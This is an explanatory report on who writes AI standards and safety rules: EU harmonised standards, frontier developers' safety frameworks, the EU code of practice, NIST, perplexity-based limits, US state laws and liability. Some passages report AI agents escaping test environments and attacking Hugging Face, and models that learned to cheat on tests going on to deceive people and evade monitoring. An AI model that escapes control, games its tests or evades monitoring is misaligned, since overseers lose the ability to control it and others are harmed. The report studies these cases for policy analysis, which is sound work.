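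The two estimates may differ less than they appear to, because "independents" could include freelance consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory grouped with business. In its sample, 65 of the 143 people worked for neither a company nor a consultancy. If all 65 fitted the questionnaire's other categories, and only seven of the 24 consultants called themselves independent, the total would be 72, just over half, and the same people would produce both estimates.

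The Commission has given both answers. In early 2025 it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". A year later it cited the questionnaire to the Ombudsman. Membership may have changed in between, but classifying participants differently would be enough to explain the discrepancy.

### Who shapes the text

Even a complete membership list would not show who influenced a standard, because many members do little. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there follow the work and at most five write. A company that pays someone to draft full-time will probably have more influence than ten academics who read the drafts at weekends.

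Companies that already have internal rules on AI also have an advantage. Drafting often begins with an open call for contributions, and a company can submit its own policy for the drafters to use. The closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change.

Large companies can also make agreement look broader than it is. They can join the national standards body in every country where they have an office, and insiders allege that some pay consultants to take part in countries where they have none. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made very similar points and turned out to share a line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also saw employees of one company support each other from different national delegations. This matters in a working group that decides by consensus, especially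 when speakers give only their name and country.

National bodies cast the formal votes, and business has a strong presence in them too. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members of the national AI committee came from industry. Only two of the 89 members of the British committee came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, and Microsoft hosted a meeting of the full committee at its Dublin office in February 2024. Heads of delegation have to present the position their national committee has agreed, so they cannot simply vote as their employer wants, but they can still affect how the committee reaches that position.

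There is also evidence on the other side. Small Business Standards, which represents firms whose interests often differ from Microsoft's, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. The consumer body ANEC contributed to the standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the drafts. Outsiders can't judge these claims because the committee's rules prevent them from comparing successive drafts and seeing who proposed each change.

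### Secrecy, costs and grants

CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that cooperate on a standard. Under their code of conduct, participants also should not reveal who said something in a meeting, or whom that person works for, unless the official minutes include it or the person agrees. Confidentiality can help experts compromise, because they can change position without embarrassing their employers, but it also hides who those employers are. Even the Commission officials with access to the committee's online platform can see only which national body appointed each expert.

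Corporate Europe Observatory asked for minutes and experts' affiliations to be made public, and for consultants to name the clients they represent. It suggested rules like those for the European Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that those rules require members to declare they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every AI supplier and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a good reason not to adopt all of the rules, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret. IEEE requires participants to disclose theirs and still has plenty of industry experts.

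The Commission also objects that CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, and that free access to drafts could reduce their sales. In a case brought by the campaign group Public.Resource.Org, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards that have become part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling does not extend to drafts or minutes, which have no legal effect. Free drafts might well reduce sales, but a list of members and their employers seems unlikely to.

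Taking part is also expensive, because national bodies charge membership fees and experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. The time required is a bigger burden. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that gathering feedback from trade unions while attending the meetings was a full-time job, and another non-profit expert needed nine months just to get access to the documents.

The Union pays some of these costs. Its annual grants average €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS, €366,000 for ETUC and €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. These grants must cover the groups' work on all standards, of which AI is a small part. An EU-funded programme for individual experts, StandICT.eu, has paid over €7 million to more than 900 people, or roughly €7,800 each, which would cover a good deal of travel but not a year of drafting. The programme may still have influenced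 the first standard, since StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists one of its fellows, Christian Grafenauer, as a convenor for EN 18286.

### The Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025, and she opened an inquiry that September. By the following spring she was satisfied that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the committee, but she still had concerns about transparency. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public should have access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

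The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions.

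The decision clears the Commission of failing in its own duties. It does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced, because the Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission.

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

Outsiders cannot see who wrote which sentence, so disputes in which large companies wanted something specific are more useful to examine. One concerned ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations should manage AI, which a Microsoft employee had edited. An expert who sat on both the international and the European committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard to use it for the quality management duty in the AI Act. This was understandable, since a single standard would save a company from running separate management systems for Europe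 and everywhere else.

The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable because it found basic differences between the standard and the Act in their aims and their definitions of risk. Risk in the standard means risk to the organisation, while in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose that fixing the bias in the hiring software would cost €500,000, and that leaving it alone would cost the company €100,000 in lost sales. A manager who considers only the risk to the company would leave the bias in place. But if the rejected applicants would lose €2 million in wages between them, the bias would cause more loss than the fix would cost. The Hand formula counts losses to other people for this reason.

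JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate European standard. According to the expert, the drafters agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping the international wording only where it fitted the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 went through its own enquiry for adoption as a European standard, but it does not satisfy Article 17 by itself.

The companies lost on the main point, which is evidence against the claim that they control the process. The Commission's power to refuse citation probably decided the outcome, because a standard without the presumption of conformity would have been of little use. But reusing international wording gives an advantage to whoever wrote it first, and corporate representatives edited six of the seven international texts for which JTC 21's progress chart named an editor. The dispute also delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

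### The postponement

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025. When it became clear they would be late, it proposed on 19 November 2025 that the duties for high-risk systems apply only once standards and other support were available. In the text it circulated in May 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) gave "the delayed preparation of standards" as one of the reasons for changing the Act. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), followed on 8 July 2026, four days before CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286.

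Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before. The deadline for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws is August 2028. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system was not delayed and took effect in August 2026. EN 18286 will therefore start to offer a presumption of compliance, upon its citation, more than a year before the duty it covers applies.

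The delay gave companies that sell high-risk systems more time, but that does not mean they caused it. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies had deliberately dragged out the work to keep decisions at the international level, but none offered direct evidence. The Commission mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise, and it also sent drafts back for more work after reviewing them. Writing standards about fundamental rights for the first time would have been slow whoever drafted them. The delay also hurt small firms, many of which were waiting for the standards to find out what the law required of them.

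Drafters of the remaining standards have nevertheless seen that late standards can postpone a law, and some of them work for companies that would benefit from another postponement. But the final law sets fixed dates, so legislators would have to vote for another delay. Under the Commission's proposal, slow drafting could itself have pushed back the duties.

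## Who decides what counts as good practice for frontier AI developers?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, wrote the first rules for this work themselves. They did so because the EU's harmonised standards cover products with a high-risk use, such as hiring software, and licensing boards have no power over the people who train general-purpose models. The developers' main document is the safety framework, in which a company states which capabilities would make a model dangerous and which tests and safeguards it will apply. Industry groups and governments have since turned parts of these frameworks into shared texts.

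### Inside a safety framework

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It tracks three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it could give someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process without people.

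OpenAI's staff first run automated tests, for which they set a warning score in advance. If a model reaches that score, they can move on to slower methods, such as asking biologists to probe it. Suppose a test has 100 questions about fixing failed laboratory experiments, and the warning score is 55 correct answers. A model that scores 58 may have crossed the High threshold, but the staff might still conclude that it hasn't, because a novice would also need equipment and practical skill.

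A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides whether to release the model. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

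The advisory group also recommends amendments, and the company's leaders decide whether to adopt them. OpenAI can therefore change a rule shortly before applying it, which a hospital can't do with the Joint Commission's requirements. A good reason to let the company revise its own text is that its staff learn about new risks first and a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. But one reason to want someone else to have a say is that the company would bear the whole cost of delaying a release, while most of the harm from a weapon would fall on other people.

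### From one company's policy to shared texts

Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies at an international summit in Seoul promised to publish their own. The EU wrote a similar requirement into its code of practice in 2025, and some American states now require frameworks by law.

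Each step made it harder for a developer to dismiss frameworks as one company's habit. They were becoming a custom, and custom can be evidence of reasonable care. But a text based on common practice tends to include only what companies already agree on. If six developers all tested for biological risk but only two promised to stop training after a bad result, a summary of common practice would include the tests and might well omit the promise.

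The newest shared text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The one-page accord sets out four layers of checks on the companies, among them evaluators from outside and independent oversight at board level (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it was only "a start".

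A one-page document has little room to define who counts as an outside evaluator or what an auditor must be allowed to see. Longer documents have to supply these details, and three organisations that write such documents work in very different ways.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The nonprofit's aims include identifying best practices for frontier safety. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on its board.

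For membership, the forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, judged by common benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. Companies slightly behind the leaders can therefore qualify. Academics and civil society groups don't train such models, so the forum planned to hear from them through an advisory board.

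The Frontier Model Forum's influence comes from writing early and in detail. Its *Publications* lists a brief on the components of safety frameworks from November 2024 and another on thresholds from February 2025, followed by longer reports on testing, safeguards and outside assessment. By July 2026 the forum had published 18 briefs and five technical reports. A civil servant writing rules on biological risk can start from these, and few other organisations have offered as much.

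The group publishes its finished briefs but does not seem to invite public comment on drafts. Some secrecy is justified because the firms also exchange information about threats and weaknesses in their models, which could help attackers if published. That is a weaker reason for secrecy about a brief on who should approve a release. Members can leave the group, and nobody has to follow its advice.

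The forum says it doesn't lobby, but it testified before a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 and regularly answers government requests for comment. These are open and legitimate ways to influence policy, and officials need the expertise. Readers of the resulting guidance should still know that the affected companies fund and oversee the forum.

### The EU code of practice

The EU gave more people a say when it wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Act imposes duties on every company that supplies such models in the Union, and the code explains how to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter is for the most capable models, which carry extra duties because they could cause what the Act calls systemic risk.

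The Commission's AI Office began the process in September 2024. It appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, to write the text. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, researchers, rights holders and civil society groups, received the drafts and could send written comments. The chairs published three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025.

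The first draft of the code named large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies had to assess, alongside cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. By the third draft, the chairs had moved it to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. Civil society groups objected that this made protecting fundamental rights optional. The final code did not restore discrimination to the compulsory list, but it requires companies to follow a structured process for identifying other systemic risks, in which they must consider risks to fundamental rights.

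A company that follows the final code therefore must look for such risks but may conclude that its model poses none. The change may reflect developers' influence, but there is also a legal argument for it. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and discrimination arguably falls outside that definition because a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one.

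The developers had extra opportunities to argue their case, because the AI Office invited them to separate workshops with the chairs as well as the meetings open to all participants. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, complained that this gave the companies privileged access. Most other participants could do little in the large online meetings except post questions and vote on them.

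The Commission had explained at the start that the chairs needed to hear from developers in detail, because developers would have to apply the code, and that all participants in the process would receive minutes of the workshops. This reasonably answers the charge of secrecy, since minutes let critics respond to what companies had said, but it is less convincing on equal treatment. A company's engineer could answer a chair's doubts on the spot, while a civil society group had to anticipate those doubts in writing. Separate workshops for experts on discrimination would have been an easy remedy.

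### Signatures and enforcement

A company that signs the code can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act. This is weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. The Commission has said it will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they keep to the code, and it can take their commitments into account when setting fines. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance in another way and can expect more questions.

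Twenty-six companies were on the first list of signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act.

A company that signs the safety chapter commits to writing a safety framework and giving the AI Office an unredacted copy. But the company still defines the framework's risk levels and decides what is acceptable, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) raises as one of its main concerns that this much discretion for developers, together with their part in setting standards, could weaken the limits on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.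 The article also finds that the code demands extensive protection against misuse, which the Act itself gives relatively little attention. The voluntary code is therefore stricter than the law in at least one respect.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not seem to have fined any company in the first four months, but this is weak evidence of how strict it will be, because an investigation could easily take longer and its early requests to companies need not be public.

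People also dispute whether anyone can correct a single provision of the code. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code allowed exceptions to the Act's requirement that developers keep information on the energy they use to build a model. The Commission answered that it could judge only whether the code as a whole was adequate, and the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). If the Commission is right, a weak clause could survive in an otherwise adequate code. Officials could still enforce the Act itself, but a company that had followed the code would have a sympathetic defence.

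### NIST and CAISI

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes guidance that companies can choose to follow. It is part of the Department of Commerce and gets most of its money from Congress. Its centre for advanced AI opened as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI works on guidance and also tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

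NIST usually publishes a draft, invites anyone to comment and then revises it. For example, it published draft guidance in July 2024 on how developers should manage the risk that people misuse their models, and a second draft in January 2025. It has also tried writing preliminary drafts of technical standards for private standards bodies to complete through their own procedures.

The Frontier Model Forum commented on work by NIST or its AI centre four times between September 2024 and March 2026, on subjects including misuse, AI testing and the security of agents. A university laboratory had the same right to comment, but the forum can draw on staff at several developers who have tested unreleased models, and the laboratory usually can't. An equal right to comment therefore does not give everyone equal influence when companies hold most of the evidence.

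NIST's own officials, rather than companies or the public, have the final say on its guidance, and they answer to the president's administration. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general framework for managing AI risks. Government control can protect guidance from industry pressure, but it also lets an administration change the guidance for political reasons.

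| | Frontier Model Forum | EU code of practice | NIST and CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Firms that develop frontier models | Independent chairs, with nearly 1,000 participants | Government staff, with comments from anyone |
| Who pays | Member firms | Mainly the Commission; participants gave their own time | Mainly Congress |
| Who sees drafts | Members and people they consult | Participants, and the public at each published draft | The public, once NIST releases a draft |
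| Who has the final say | The forum, which a board of member firms oversees | The chairs on the wording; the Commission and member states on whether it is adequate | NIST, under the current administration |
| Can a company opt out? | Yes | Yes, but the AI Act still applies | Yes |

The last row best indicates whether a text can constrain a reluctant company. A developer that dislikes the forum's advice or NIST's guidance can ignore it, at least until a court or legislature adopts it. A developer that rejects the EU code still has to satisfy the Commission or stop supplying its model in Europe.

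### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

None of these texts sets a common limit on how capable a model may become. In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to slow down together. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way to measure the pace (Pachocki, 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Eight days later Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, included the idea in a broader proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

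OpenAI's Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to pass each limit only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argues that developers need shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. In September, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped its closed training environment. It describes the competitive disadvantage as "real".

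The proposed measure, perplexity, records how well a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learn during pretraining to predict the next one. If a model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next, its average loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and its perplexity is e^L. Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, so it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives each of them a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

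OpenAI published this loss for its own models for the first time. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

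Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has an advantage over computing power, which the EU uses to help decide which models pose systemic risk, because companies keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. A company that halved the computing it needed could fall below a computing limit with the same model, but the model's perplexity would be unchanged. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, made a similar point, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits.

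But comparing companies would be difficult. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*), which rivals presumably can't use. Models also divide text into tokens differently. If two models have the same total loss of 100 on a document, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 1.25. Measuring loss per character would fix this. Developers would still need a shared test text and would have to keep it out of their training data, because a model trained on it would predict it unusually well.

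The larger gap is in enforcement. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the education researcher Stephen Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that moves only after a company proves its safeguards could still delay a release for years. But it is a fair criticism of the current text, which no company could violate because it contains no number.

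### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's pretraining losses and offered to work on shared measures (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss doesn't measure any of the improvement from this second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for doing them well.

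Anthropic's figures make the problem clear. As 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, reports, the company compared loss with its own index of overall capability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement among developers not to let the loss fall below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Scores on the index also rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, with almost no change in loss.

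A loss limit might still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* analyzes reasoning models that anyone can download. Their capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the result held for the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve their speed. But it might not hold, because companies under a limit would move money and staff from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and capability at a fixed perplexity could then rise faster than it has so far.

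That shift could also make models less safe, because a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them. According to 极客慢生活, Anthropic found in November 2025 that models which had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations. This is a serious objection to limiting loss alone, but Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two companies disagree less than it might appear. Kaplan wants limits that also reflect a model's overall capability after training and its tendency to evade monitoring.

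These additions would bring back the difficulties of the company frameworks. Pretraining loss is a single number that a company can calculate the same way each time, while the result of a test for evading monitors depends on who designs it and whether the model detects that it is being tested. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims. A rival would have the expertise to find a flaw and a commercial reason to look for one. But two companies that wanted to release new models soon would also have a reason to be lenient with each other.

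## How do laws and courts use the developers' own standards?

Three American states require each large developer to follow its own safety framework, while OpenAI and Anthropic are still debating shared limits. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 repeat most of its wording. Anything a developer publishes can also be evidence for or against it in a lawsuit.

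### The three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Laws in New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. Smaller developers must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but the penalty clauses in all three laws name only large developers.

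A large developer must publish a framework on catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including which capabilities count as dangerous, what safeguards they require, and how the company uses outside testers, but the developer decides what to write on each. When it releases a model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

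The developer must then "comply with" its framework, which makes its promises enforceable. For example, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the release of a model that reaches its High threshold. If OpenAI released such a model without them, California could seek a penalty. But OpenAI can change this requirement without any official's approval, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

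| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who checks | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports | A new office receives reports and can write rules | An independent auditor reviews compliance every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

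New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can demand further reports. The large developers fund this office.

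Illinois is the only one of the three to require annual independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded final passage, lets the auditor see unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and make no copies. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties and describes any material deviations.

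The audit covers whether the developer followed its framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. A company that promised to test for biological risk "where appropriate" could pass easily.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Even the smallest large developer takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue, though one failure might involve several violations. An official finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed.

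### Best practice that developers help to write

The first of the ten subjects is how the developer approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer does not have to adopt any particular standard. But if it writes in its framework that it follows NIST's guidance on misuse, borrows parts of ISO/IEC 42001 and considers the Frontier Model Forum's briefs, it must then do those things.

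The reference to industry consensus is partly circular, because frontier developers oversee the forum and supply much of the practice that its briefs describe. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but added that not all of them disclosed enough.

The clause is defensible because legislators cannot amend a statute every time a test goes out of date. NIST and the international bodies also provide some check on what companies agree among themselves. But SB 53 gives no official the power to reject a developer's framework, whereas the European Commission can reject a standard that falls short, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001.

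A bill introduced in May in the New York State Senate (2026) would require the new office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. Another State Senate bill would have outside verifiers check every year whether developers follow their frameworks.

### Enforcement so far

No developer seems to have paid a penalty under SB 53 in its first eleven months. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had said that the model was the first to reach the High category for cybersecurity in the company's framework. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. To win such a case, the attorney general would have to show which safeguards the framework required at that level and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI wrote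 the framework, and any vagueness in it would make this harder to prove.

A more serious case began in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

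The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. These older laws let the state ask for more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that SB 53 provides only fines for a breach of a framework, whereas Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them.

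The attack may not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is $1 billion in property damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's own standards are central to California's suit against the company. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while failing to follow its internal policies. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If each loss of control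 counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe about $400,000 between them, though a court might count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. But even if every lab's agents sometimes escape, a court can ask, as in the tugboat case, whether all the labs should have been more careful.

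The Florida Attorney General's office had sued OpenAI in June under the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices law, alleging that the company misrepresented ChatGPT and released it carelessly. Neither state seems to have obtained a judgment yet. Bonta has since joined a state senator in introducing a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

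### A negligence claim, step by step

Suppose an agent escapes from a developer's test and shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital has to postpone emergency surgery on a patient called Omar, who is left disabled. Omar sues the developer for negligence.

Omar first has to show that the developer owed him a duty of care. This should be fairly easy, because American law generally expects anyone whose actions create a risk of physical injury to take reasonable care, even towards strangers. None of the three state laws gives him a right to sue over violations, but all three preserve duties under other laws. The hospital would find it harder to recover lost income, because courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

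The framework can also help Omar with the next step, proving breach. If the developer had promised that staff would review alerts from its tests within an hour, and they took two days, his lawyer could argue that the company had considered a faster review necessary and feasible. Courts generally treat a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care, but not as the legal standard. Otherwise the companies with the strictest rules would be the easiest to sue. If the framework discusses loss of control, the developer will also find it difficult to claim that nobody could have foreseen the escape.

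The developer's risk assessments might supply numbers for the Hand formula. Suppose the developer estimated the yearly chance of a harmful escape at 5% and the likely harm at $100 million, and found that round-the-clock monitoring would cut the chance to 1% for $3 million a year. The monitoring would prevent $4 million of expected harm a year, which is more than its cost, so the developer would be negligent under the formula if it didn't use it. If the developer had never made these estimates, Omar's experts would have to work them out from much less information.

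The developer could use the same kinds of documents in its defence, to show that it followed its framework, that the framework matched those of its competitors, and that it had applied NIST's guidance. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary guidance such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework can already carry legal weight, because American courts ask what practice was reasonable. But NIST's framework calls for companies to measure and manage their risks without setting how much risk is acceptable, so each side could probably find an expert to say that the framework supported it. Evidence of common practice is also weaker when it comes from a handful of companies, most of which belong to the same industry forum.

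Causation may be the hardest part of Omar's case. He has to show that prompt review of the alerts would more likely than not have stopped the attack in time. If the agent shut down the hospital within 20 minutes, reviewing the alerts within an hour would have been too late, and Omar would not win on the broken promise. His argument would be much stronger if the attack lasted two and a half days, like the one on Hugging Face. He would normally lose if experts agreed that prompt review would have stopped only four in ten such attacks in time.

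Most of the evidence would be on the developer's servers. A court can order a company to hand over its logs, but Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered even his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. An injured patient would have far less money and staff to pursue the records than the state of California.

### Does liability discourage promises?

A developer's lawyers have good reason to advise against specific commitments. A promise to have biologists spend 200 hours probing each new model before release is easy to break, and breaking it could lead to a fine under SB 53, a claim of deception and an argument for negligence. A promise to test "as appropriate" carries much less risk. SB 53 excuses inaccurate statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its own framework.

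Developers also have reasons to promise more. A detailed framework that a company follows is better evidence of care than a vague one, and New York law requires detail. How much a company promises probably depends on whether it expects to keep its promises. A careful developer gains a defence by writing down what it already does, while a developer in a hurry will want as much discretion as possible.

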